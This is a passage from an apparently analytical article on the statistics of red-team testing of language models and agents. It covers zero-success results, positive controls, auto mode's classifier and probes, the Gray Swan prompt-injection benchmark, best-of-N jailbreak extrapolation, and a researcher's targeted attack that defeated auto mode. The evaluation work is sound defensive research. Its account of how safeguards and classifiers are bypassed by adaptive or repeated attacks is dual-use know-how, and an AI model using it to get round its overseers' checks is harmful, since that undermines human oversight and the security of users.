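The paper also compares a zero with one success in 520 attempts. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one success gives a ratio of 1.54 and a zero gives 0.77, so the success is stronger evidence of danger than the zero is of safety. The two are equally strong when the unsafe rate is about 0.13%. At an unsafe rate of 1%, Kaur calculates that the zero provides 1.4 times as much evidence as the single success, measured by the logarithm of the ratio.

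That last figure compares two results that both favour the acceptable rate, so it doesn't show that a clean test can outweigh a confirmed failure. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, one success is fewer than either hypothesis predicts, so it favours the acceptable rate, with a ratio of 0.15 against 0.07 for no successes. Kaur notes this change in which rate a single success favours, and treats whether a system can produce a harmful output at all as a separate question, which a reproduced failure answers and a clean benchmark tells us almost nothing about.

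### How much depends on the chosen rates

The test doesn't determine p₁ or p₀. Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the unsafe rate because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. With an unsafe rate of 0.1%, reaching a likelihood ratio of 1/10 then takes 4,602 attempts. The tester would need 2,558 attempts if the acceptable rate were a tenth of the unsafe rate, and about 23,000 if it were nine tenths.

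Zero successes give the strongest evidence against a success rate of p₁ when the alternative is a system on which attacks never succeed. The likelihood ratio is then (1 − p₁)^n, the same quantity that defines the exact bound. For p₁ = 0.1%, 2,995 attempts without a success give a ratio of 1/20. If the alternative is instead an acceptable rate above zero, the same attempts give weaker evidence.

Comparing only two rates can also understate the evidence from a zero result, because an unsafe system might have a rate well above 0.1%. Splitting the unsafe hypothesis equally between 0.1% and 1% lowers the ratio for 520 clean attempts from 0.77 to 0.39, since a system with a 1% rate would almost certainly have shown a success. A small suite can therefore rule out the worst systems even when it can't distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%.

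The formula also assumes independent attempts, so clustering raises the number needed, as Kaur acknowledges.

The harm rates in the paper are also assumptions, based on published estimates that Kaur describes as sparse. Some passages treat the rate as a fact about a kind of harm. In one, a laboratory running AdvBench on a category with a 1% base rate may claim a tenfold shift towards safety. But if the system really had a 1% rate, it would be the unsafe system, and the shift would be a mistake. The calculation makes sense if 1% is the rate the laboratory has decided it can't tolerate, a choice it can make before it knows anything about the system's actual rate.

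### Suites that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

The success rate also depends on the attacks. Kaur therefore replaces p₁ and p₀ with q₁, the probability that a particular test procedure succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀, the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio for n failed trials is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n. The values below are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

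| Procedure | q₁ | q₀ | Failed trials | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.77 |
| Adaptive campaign that separates the two well | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 |
| Adaptive campaign that hardly separates them | 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 |

One failed campaign of the second kind provides as much evidence that a system is safe as about 4,400 failed fixed prompts. Five failed campaigns of the third kind provide slightly less evidence than one of the second, although both kinds break 90% of unsafe systems. If a procedure breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often, its failure provides no evidence about whether the system is safe.

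If a suite's attacks are so well known that every current system blocks them, q₁ and q₀ are both close to zero and the ratio also stays near 1, whether the suite contains a hundred attacks or a million.

#### Positive controls

A tester can measure q₁ by running the same suite of attacks on a positive control, a system known to be vulnerable. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the attacks succeed against them. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a system that everyone accepts as safe enough. An upper limit on q₀ is sufficient, since overestimating q₀ makes a result of zero successes look less informative than it is.

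Anthropic's browser tests include good controls. The testers chose environments in which the agent always sees the attack. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.8 and in 71 against Claude Mythos 5. With auto mode on, an attack still succeeded in one scenario against Opus 4.8. The suite could therefore record a success even with the safeguards running, which makes the zeros for the other models more credible.

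In the Trajectory Labs test, GPT-5.6 Sol serves as a partial control. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access, so at least some of them worked on a current model. But GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, so we can't tell from its results whether everything worked properly in Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.7 would have been the most natural control, because the attackers had optimised their attacks against it, but Anthropic's announcement gives no result for that model.

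A control can also be too easy. Attacks that break a defenceless model 90% of the time may break a moderately unsafe one far less often, and the moderately unsafe one is usually what a developer might release by mistake. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it. The attacks' success rate on the control would then exaggerate how well the suite can expose the system under test.

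### Whether a safeguard caused the zero

To find out whether a safeguard works, the tester needs to know how often attacks succeed without it. Two of the auto mode results with zero successful attacks include this baseline, and they lead to very different conclusions.

#### Trajectory Labs

Anthropic reports an average attack success rate of 0.09% without safeguards. If auto mode had no effect on a model's rate and attempts were independent, a model with that average rate would still have a 52% chance of producing the published per-model result of zero successes in 720 attempts.

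Zero successes across three models is somewhat stronger evidence. If the success rate were exactly 0.09%, all 2,160 attempts would fail 14% of the time. But that baseline rate is uncertain, since it probably comes from only two successes. If auto mode makes no difference, each of those successes was equally likely to occur with it on or off, so the chance that both occurred with it off is one in four.

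If we treat the 0.09% success rate as exact, a red team would need to run about 3,300 attempts against a single model to reduce the chance of seeing no successes to 5%.

#### Browser tests of Claude Opus 5

In the browser tests, the attack success rate against Opus 5 fell from 3.70% without safeguards to zero with auto mode. The 3.70% is a share of attempts, but The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figure after mentioning 129 test scenarios and doesn't explain this. Anthropic's system card reports that attacks without safeguards succeeded in 11 scenarios, whereas a reader of the article could easily conclude that they succeeded in about five.

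The testers used the same scenarios in both conditions, so the simplest analysis is to count the scenarios whose outcome changed. In 11 scenarios, attacks succeeded only without auto mode, and there were no scenarios where they succeeded only with it. If auto mode had no effect, attacks in each of these 11 scenarios would have been equally likely to succeed only with it or only without it. The chance that they would succeed only without it in all 11 is 0.5^11, or one in 2,048. This calculation, called the sign test, is valid however correlated the ten attempts within a scenario are, but it assumes that the scenarios are independent.

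The browser test is much better evidence for the safeguard because the unprotected model had weaknesses for the safeguard to cover. The upper bounds for the two tests don't show this difference. Counting by scenario, they are 4.08% for 0 of 72 and 2.3% for 0 of 129, less than a factor of two apart.

An attack provides information about a safeguard only if it would succeed without that safeguard. The next table gives an upper bound on the share of such attacks that auto mode lets through, counting only these attacks as trials. The Claude models in the browser rows used extended thinking.

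| Test | Fell without safeguards | Fell with auto mode | Upper bound on the share let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, three models | 2 attempts (inferred) | 0 | 78% |
| Browser, Sonnet 5 | 9 scenarios | 0 | 28% |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 11 scenarios | 0 | 24% |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 81 scenarios | 1 | 5.7% |
| Browser, Mythos 5 | 71 scenarios | 0 | 4.1% |

These bounds are slightly too low, since in some scenarios an attack that succeeded once might have failed on a second try even without auto mode. Still, the Opus 4.8 result, with one successful attack, is better evidence for the safeguard than the Opus 5 result, with none. A developer who wants to test a safeguard should use a weak model or choose attacks that succeed without it.

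Codex's automatic review reduced the number of successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42 in 720 attempts. The remaining rate is far from zero, but this is much stronger evidence that the review helps than the Trajectory Labs test provides for auto mode.

Claude Cowork, the product in which the testers ran these models, always uses probes to scan incoming material for injections, even with auto mode off. Anthropic removed those probes for the browser baseline to measure the model alone. The fall from 3.70% to zero is therefore the combined effect of the probes and the classifier, and a user who switches on auto mode in Cowork gets a smaller reduction.

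### Rates too low for any affordable test

However good the suite, some claims need more attempts than anyone can run. If N is the largest affordable number of independent attempts and the acceptable rate is r times the unsafe one, Kaur's formula gives the lowest unsafe rate for which a zero can reach the likelihood ratio τ:

p_min ≈ −ln τ/(N × (1 − r)).

With 100,000 attempts and r = 0.5, zero successes halves the odds only if the unsafe rate is at least 0.0014%, or about one in 72,000. A tenfold reduction requires a rate of at least one in 22,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger falls below this boundary, because nobody has good estimates for the rarest and most catastrophic ones. For any that do, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

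Engineers faced the same limit when testing aircraft software. Some critical equipment needed a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

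Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. Someone who starts with no particular belief about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To have the same confidence in a billion more hours, they would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours first. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours could justify a median time to failure of a million hours only if they more or less believed that figure from the start.

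#### Why redundancy didn't solve the problem

Combining several imperfect programs seemed to offer a way around the limit. Suppose a system runs three versions of a program and follows the majority, and each version fails once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. Engineers could then estimate each version's failure rate and use those estimates to calculate the system's much lower rate.

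Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could verify that the versions fail independently. The system could meet its target failure rate only if no two versions failed together more often than that rate, so checking for joint failures would take as long as testing the whole system. Knight and Leveson had already found evidence against independence when they ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and saw many more coincident failures than independent failures would produce. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others, so even separately written versions tend to fail on the same ones.

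Anthropic's system card describes auto mode's two layers as failing independently, because the probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions. If each layer missed 1% of attacks, 0.01% would get past both if the failures were independent, but up to 1% could if they weren't. To show with 95% confidence that the combined rate is below 1%, a tester would need to run 299 attacks that would succeed without the two layers and see all of them blocked. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take 29,956.

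#### What cheaper testing changed

Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test software and the judge were completely trustworthy.

If there is a 1% chance that a fault in the judge prevents it from recording any success, an unsafe system has at least a 1% chance of a clean result no matter how many attacks the tester runs. The likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe can therefore never fall below 1/100. If a regulator needs a ratio of 1/1,000, the tester can reach it only by checking the judge.

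The limit on what testing can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence available and the money for testing. It applies to a claim together with the confidence someone wants in it. Littlewood and Strigini said they had never proposed a fixed limit, although other writers had credited them with one, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. If a requirement is beyond what testing can demonstrate, they saw three honest options: deploy the system with limited confidence, don't deploy it, or set a less strict requirement and defend it openly as a political decision about acceptable risk.

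## Estimating risk at the scale of real use

An upper bound of 0.415% per attempt sounds small, but attackers can try again, and a widely used agent may meet the same kind of attack many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Inserting the exact bound for zero successes in n attempts gives

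1 − 0.05^(k/n).

### From one attempt to many

The table applies this formula to 0 successes in 720 independent attempts. The last column gives a Bayesian prediction, k/(n + k + 1), which assumes a uniform prior.

| Further attempts (k) | Upper bound on the chance of at least one success | Bayesian prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.415% | 0.14% |
| 15 | 6% | 2% |
| 100 | 34% | 12% |
| 720 | 95% | 50% |
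| 7,200 | almost 100% | 91% |

The 95% at k = 720 is an upper bound on the chance that an attack gets through, so it doesn't mean that one probably will. A clean test therefore gives almost no information about whether a second run of the same length would also be clean. The Bayesian prediction averages over the success rates that remain plausible, and is about one half for a second run of the same length. With the Jeffreys prior instead, it is 29% for 720 further attempts and 70% for 7,200.

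For a product with many users, the expected number of successful attacks is often easier to interpret. At the upper bound, a million exposures would produce about 4,150. The posterior mean under the uniform prior gives about 1,390. If the 720 attempts count as only 72 independent ones, the upper bound rises to about 41,000.

An exposure here is one instance of the agent reading an attack of the tested kind, and exposures are much rarer than sessions. If one session in 10,000 contained such an attack, a million sessions would include 100 exposures. At the upper bound on the success rate, those exposures would produce 0.42 successes on average, with a 34% chance of at least one. The number of exposures has to come from monitoring real use, because the red-team test only provides information about the success rate per exposure.

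To claim at most one expected success per million exposures, a tester would need about three million independent attempts without a success. At a rate of one per million, a million exposures would still produce at least one success 63% of the time.

### Retries on one target and attempts on many

The formula gives every attempt the same probability of success. If attacks succeed within a few tries in some scenarios and never succeed in others, an attacker who keeps trying one scenario gets a different result from one who tries many scenarios once each.

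The next table shows what ten failed runs in each of 72 scenarios can rule out, whatever the mix of easy and hard scenarios. It assumes that the scenarios are a random sample and that runs of the same scenario are independent given that scenario's success rate.

| Attempts (k) | Upper bound, all k on one new scenario | Upper bound, one on each of k new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.08% | 34% |
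| 15 | 6% | 46% |
| 100 | 34% | 98% |

The columns differ because each assumes a different worst case. For retries on one scenario, the worst case is that every scenario is equally weak, with a success rate of 0.415% per attempt, so each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If vulnerability is uneven, a scenario where many attempts have failed is probably one of the hard ones, and further attempts help less. For attempts spread over many scenarios, the worst case is that the first attempt always succeeds in 4.08% of scenarios and no attempt ever succeeds in the rest. Either system would withstand all 720 attempts 5% of the time.

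In Anthropic's computer-use test without added safeguards, all the successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Applying the average rate of 0.54% to every scenario would predict at least one success within 200 tries in 66% of scenarios, but the actual share was only 7%. In the coding test, the same calculation gives 67%, and the actual share was 33%.

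Unevenness also matters when many users encounter the same attack. Anthropic points out in its system card that one payload on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read that page, this is closer to 10,000 retries of one attack than to 10,000 different attacks. A few such pages might therefore cause a great deal of harm while most cause none.

A product can also change its behaviour during a series of retries. According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If an attacker keeps trying, the user could therefore replace the classifier in deciding which commands to approve. Paid testers in Anthropic's study caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands shown to them, so the success rate measured in auto mode may not apply to those later attempts.

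### The Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic's system card reports success rates for one attempt and for fifteen on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American government AI institutes. This benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored at or near the best possible for several releases. It has 28 scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use. Participants in a red-teaming exercise searched for attacks, and the organisers kept 1,130 that worked well across several target models.

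| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if all attempts were alike and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Allowing fifteen attempts raised the success rate for all three models by less than the simple formula predicts, as uneven vulnerability would. Rounding of the 0.2% explains some of the gap for Opus 5 but not the much larger gap for Sol. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the other developers' public services may have included some.

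Even if each attack had a 0.2% chance of succeeding, as with Opus 5 here, there would be a 24% chance that all 720 independent attempts would fail.

The gap between the simple formula's estimate and the measured success rate grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark broke that older model 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in a hundred. If each attempt had succeeded independently with a constant 4.7% probability, the rates would have been 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

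#### The competition behind it

The benchmark builds on the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, which used a different set of 41 scenarios: 18 with tools such as email, 15 in software repositories and eight on graphical interfaces. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and marked one place where the attacker could insert text. Participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause. They knew more than real attackers usually do, but they couldn't continue an attack over several turns.

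The organisers hid the models' names and offered $40,000 in prizes. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's reply to the user on criteria such as concealment. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so participants didn't appear to be running out of attacks that worked.

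Those percentages depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants saw how the agent responded, then submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for a verdict. Successes make up 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of submitted ones. The 3.2% figure counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure.

### Extrapolating from successes with SABER

If some attacks succeed, a tester can use the pattern of successes to predict what a more persistent attacker would achieve. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* proposes a method called SABER for jailbreaks, in three steps:

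1. Attack each harmful request n times and count the successes for each request.
2. Find the beta distribution of success rates that makes these counts most probable. This is the beta-binomial model used earlier for clustered attempts, with parameters α and β.
3. Use the fitted distribution to calculate the share of requests that would survive N attempts, where N is much larger than n.

For large N, the surviving share follows a power law:

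1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The parameter α describes how many requests have success rates close to zero. If α is small, there are many such requests, and extra attempts break them slowly. At α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts reduce the surviving share by a factor of 2.5.

The constant C is hard to estimate, so the preferred version of SABER replaces it with the measured ASR@n:

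ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

With Opus 4.5, for example, the surviving share fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37% after a hundred, which corresponds to an α of about 0.25. If the same power law continued, about 21% (37% × 0.56) would survive a thousand attempts, giving an ASR@1000 of about 79%.

#### How accurate the predictions were

The experiments used 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, both now old) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points over the twelve combinations, compared with 12.04 points for the simpler method. SABER's worst prediction was 82.5%, when the true figure was 88.6%.

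The simpler method applies 1 − (1 − p)^N to each request separately, using its observed success rate as p. If all 100 attempts at a request failed, p is zero, and the method predicts that no number of further attempts will succeed. SABER avoids this by using information from other requests. If many of them had only one or two successes in 100 attempts, those with none probably have low but positive success rates.

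More attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters and capitals succeeded less often on the first attempt than suffixes written by a trained model, but overtook them by the fifteenth.

The true ASR@1000 was at least 72% in all twelve combinations. The experiments therefore show that SABER works when a persistent attacker succeeds on most requests, but they don't test it on a system where the attacker fails on almost all of them.

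#### Why an all-zero result predicts zero for ever

When no attack succeeds, SABER has no successes to learn from. Step 2 looks for the beta distribution that makes the counts most probable, and 720 failures are most probable if the success rate is zero. The fit therefore pushes α towards zero or β towards infinity. With ASR@n at zero and α approaching zero, the prediction becomes

1 − (1 − 0) × (n/N)^0 = 0

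for every N. The confidence interval doesn't help, because it relies on a standard error for α, and the usual formula for that error breaks down when the best fit lies at the edge of the permitted range.

A tester could borrow α from a weaker system, but this carries the same risk as borrowing ρ, because SABER's parameters describe a particular combination of attacker, model, judge and requests. The exact bound at the start of this section is less precise than a fitted curve, but it remains valid when every count is zero.

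#### Predicting the first failure

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, was designed for cases where the event may not happen before the study ends. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the number of responses a model generates before the first unsafe one. If the tester stops after ten safe responses to a prompt, the analyst records only that the first unsafe response comes after the tenth.

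The method trains a model to predict this waiting time for each prompt, then uses separate prompts to correct the predictions. The result is a lower bound, such as "at least 50 safe responses", set to hold for, say, 90% of new prompts. The prompts must be a random sample, but the responses to one prompt may depend on each other in any way. Before seeing the responses, the tester must also decide how many times to run each prompt.

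Such a bound can't extend beyond the largest number of tries tested on any prompt. With this method, ten runs of every scenario therefore can't support a claim about a hundred retries. Davidov and colleagues stay within a fixed budget by choosing some prompts at random for long runs, with known probabilities, and weighting the results to account for those probabilities.

### A rate over outputs and a rate over attacks

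Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on another. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of a harmful output. The attack success rate in most red-team results is the average of these probabilities over many prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety tests have concentrated on finding dangerous prompts and neglected rare outputs from prompts that look safe.

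To show what a single run misses, Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They first recorded each model's answer when it always chose the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers per request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one run | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
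| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures are reliable only if the judge is very accurate, because false alarms add up when a tester runs the same prompt thousands of times to find a rare harmful answer. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a prompt that never produced a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of at least one recorded success in 10,000 runs.

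The two kinds of rate also call for different research methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats work on rare outputs for a fixed prompt as complementary to work on rare inputs. Wu and Hilton formalised the problem of rare inputs, asking how often a randomly drawn prompt leads to a specified output when the model doesn't choose its words at random.

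### Forecasting from output probabilities

A failed attack is recorded as zero whether it had a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding or came close. A developer can often tell these cases apart, because the model calculates a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) before choosing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict model failures that a small test is unlikely to contain.

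They call the probability that a query produces a specified behaviour its elicitation probability. Their forecast works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of queries, for example 1,000, and calculate the elicitation probability of each.
2. Select the ten highest. Most of the risk in real use usually comes from the few most dangerous queries.
3. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed them.
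4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the most dangerous one in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The line implies that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million and the top 0.1% at least one in 100,000. Then −log p (in base 10) falls from 6 to 5, or by a sixth. Reducing it by a sixth twice more gives a probability of about 0.03% for the top query in 100,000.

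Jones and colleagues tested this on several older Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Another model generated 100,000 queries per substance. For most experiments, they measured the probability that the tested model would write one particular sentence of instructions, which takes a single calculation.

In 72% of cases, forecasts made from at most 1,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the true highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Some of the other forecasts were much further off, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

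They also tested whether different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead a model to choose harmful options in multiple-choice questions. The average error in the forecast maximum probability was 0.05 overall. The method was less accurate in the cases most like a clean red-team result, with an average error of 0.14 when no tested prompt had made the harmful option more likely than not.

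The forecast also assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues mention that attackers may adjust their queries to the model. That problem is separate from having a larger number of queries. An attack on an agent can also succeed through many different sequences of tool calls, so the probability of one exact sequence may be far below the overall probability of success.

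### Sampling rare outputs more often

Importance sampling estimates a rare event by making it common and then correcting for having done so. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe version).

The average of these weights, with safe answers counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate. Suppose the original model produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs and the unsafe version does so half the time. If each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version, it gets a weight of 1/5,000. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 answers are harmful, so the weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would produce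 no harmful answers 95% of the time.

Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, which pushes it towards harmful answers. Too strong a push produces harmful answers that the original model would almost never write, which makes the estimate erratic. They therefore mix the unsafe model's word probabilities with the original's, or return to the original model after the first few words. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

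With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the method's estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. However, the comparison left out every request for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer, so the method hasn't been tested against ordinary sampling on the requests that look safest. Some of its estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to check with any practical number of ordinary samples.

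Small changes in wording had large effects. Another model rewrote each request in 25 ways, without trying to attack the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most dangerous rewording. An accurate estimate of the rate of harmful answers to one prompt can therefore be a very poor guide to the rate across prompts with the same meaning.

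To estimate the wider risk, Angell and colleagues combined many prompts. If a share F of prompts has a harm probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − F^n. They estimated F from 30% of 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the results for the rest. Because they split the rewordings at random, most of the rest were probably rewordings of requests already in the first group, so entirely new requests would be a harder test.

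The method requires the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial products rarely have. The experiments also covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying. An agent's run also involves web pages, tool results and several decisions, so the tester would need to simulate or replay these while tracking the model's output probabilities at each step.

### Proving that a rate is above zero

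When sampling finds no successful attacks, it gives an upper bound on the risk that is above zero but a lower bound of exactly zero, however long the test. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) obtains a positive lower bound by searching for harmful outputs instead of waiting for them to appear by chance.

All possible answers to a fixed prompt form a tree. Each branch adds one token, and the model supplies that token's probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance that the model will write that text. If the first three tokens have probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the model starts its answer this way once in a million runs on average. If the text is already harmful at that point, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the probability of a harmful answer to the prompt is at least one in a million.

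Adding up the harmful branches found so far gives a valid lower bound, because unexplored branches can only increase the total. The search can therefore use unreliable shortcuts. Nazeri and colleagues use directions in the model's internal activations associated with harmful answers to decide which branches to explore first. If these directions are misleading, the search finds less, so the lower bound is weaker but still valid. Unlike a 95% confidence bound, which can be wrong 5% of the time, this bound always holds if the judge labels the text correctly and harmful text remains harmful whatever follows.

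The search can show that a given prompt can produce harm, even if thousands of ordinary runs were clean. A search that finds nothing doesn't establish that the prompt is safe, because it leaves the lower bound on the probability of harm at zero. A positive result for one prompt also gives only a weak lower bound for a whole suite. If one of 72 equally weighted prompts has a harm probability of at least one in a million and nothing is known about the others, the average rate over the suite is at least one in 72 million.

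## Allowing for attacks the suite did not contain

Attackers don't have to use the tested attacks or anything like them. The upper bound on the success rate from 0 successes in 720 attempts applies only to the attack distribution that the testers sampled. More attempts from that distribution would lower the bound but wouldn't make it apply to a different distribution.

### A weakness that is rare in the test

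Kaur gives a short proof, which is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that technique A always works against a system and no other technique does. The testers' method produces technique A once in 10,000 attacks, so the success rate over their distribution is 0.01%. There is a 93% chance that all 720 attempts fail, and the resulting upper bound of 0.415% is correct for that distribution. Attackers who have heard of technique A use it in 99% of their attempts, so they succeed 99% of the time.

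Running 30,000 attempts would probably expose technique A, but only because the testers' method sometimes produces it. If the method never produced it, even a million attempts would not expose it.

To apply the bound to real attackers, the tester has to assume something about how often they use each type of attack. If they use no type more than c times as often as the suite does, their success rate is at most c times the suite's. The bound rises from 0.415% to 4.15% with c = 10, and reaches 100% with c = 241.

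The test results don't determine c. Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries from ordinary users and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. A comparison with real attack traffic would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of it.

Software engineers have debated a similar problem. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) recounts John Rushby's 1992 argument that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because similar loads have similar effects, whereas a tiny change in a program's input can produce completely different behaviour. Rushby therefore saw little justification for extrapolating from tested cases to untested ones. Böhme replies that modern statistical methods don't need continuity. That is true for further inputs from the same source, because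 a random sample represents them however irregular the program is. But to extrapolate to inputs from another source, the tester needs similar inputs to produce similar behaviour, which Rushby argued software does not guarantee. Language models can be just as discontinuous, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded harmful requests.

### The average attack and the best attack

The attack success rate is an average over attacks. It describes the risk from attackers who choose without knowing what works, but a capable attacker looks for the best attack and keeps using it. If 99 techniques never work and one works 60% of the time, the average success rate is 0.6%, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed 60% of the time.

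"Robust" usually refers to the worst case. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measures robustness against the strongest possible attacker, who adapts to the defence and has no artificial limit on computing power.

A test with no successes bounds the worst case much less tightly than the average. The next table shows the upper bound on a single technique's success rate, by how many of the 720 independent attempts used it.

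| Failed attempts with the technique | Upper bound on its success rate |
|---|---|
| 72 | 4.08% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 0 | 100% |

### The later attack on auto mode

In July 2026, before the company published the Trajectory Labs results, Anthropic's Cat Wu told an audience that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", as Willison recorded. The 720 failed attempts can't support this claim about the worst case.

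Within weeks of the published result of zero successful attacks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a targeted attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code…*. He reported that the attack worked in 60% to 80% of runs, in small samples of five runs each.

Five runs are enough to show that the attack's success rate is high. If the rate is p, the chance of at least three successes in five independent runs is

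10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The probability of at least three successes in five is 5% when p is about 19%, so three successes in five give a 95% lower bound on p of about 19%. Four successes in five give a lower bound of 34%.

The lower bound of 19% is about 46 times the upper bound of 0.415% from the Trajectory Labs test. The bounds can differ this much because they describe different attacks. Trajectory Labs tested indirect prompt injection, whereas Willison added on 30 August that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, so more runs of the 72 scenarios would have been very unlikely to reveal Rehberger's attack. Pooling three successes in five with 0 in 720 gives a rate of 0.41%, which describes neither set of attacks.

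Rehberger developed an attack until it worked and then measured how reliably it worked. The 60% to 80% is therefore also not an average over everything an attacker might try, and it doesn't show how often other researchers would find such an attack. He called his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

Anthropic had said in its announcement that auto mode reduces risk for most users but doesn't eliminate it, and advised people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. According to Rehberger's paraphrase in The Next Web, the company responded to his report by calling auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". This position is consistent with both results but much more modest than Wu's remark.

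### Defences that first scored near zero

Other defences have had the same problem as auto mode. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

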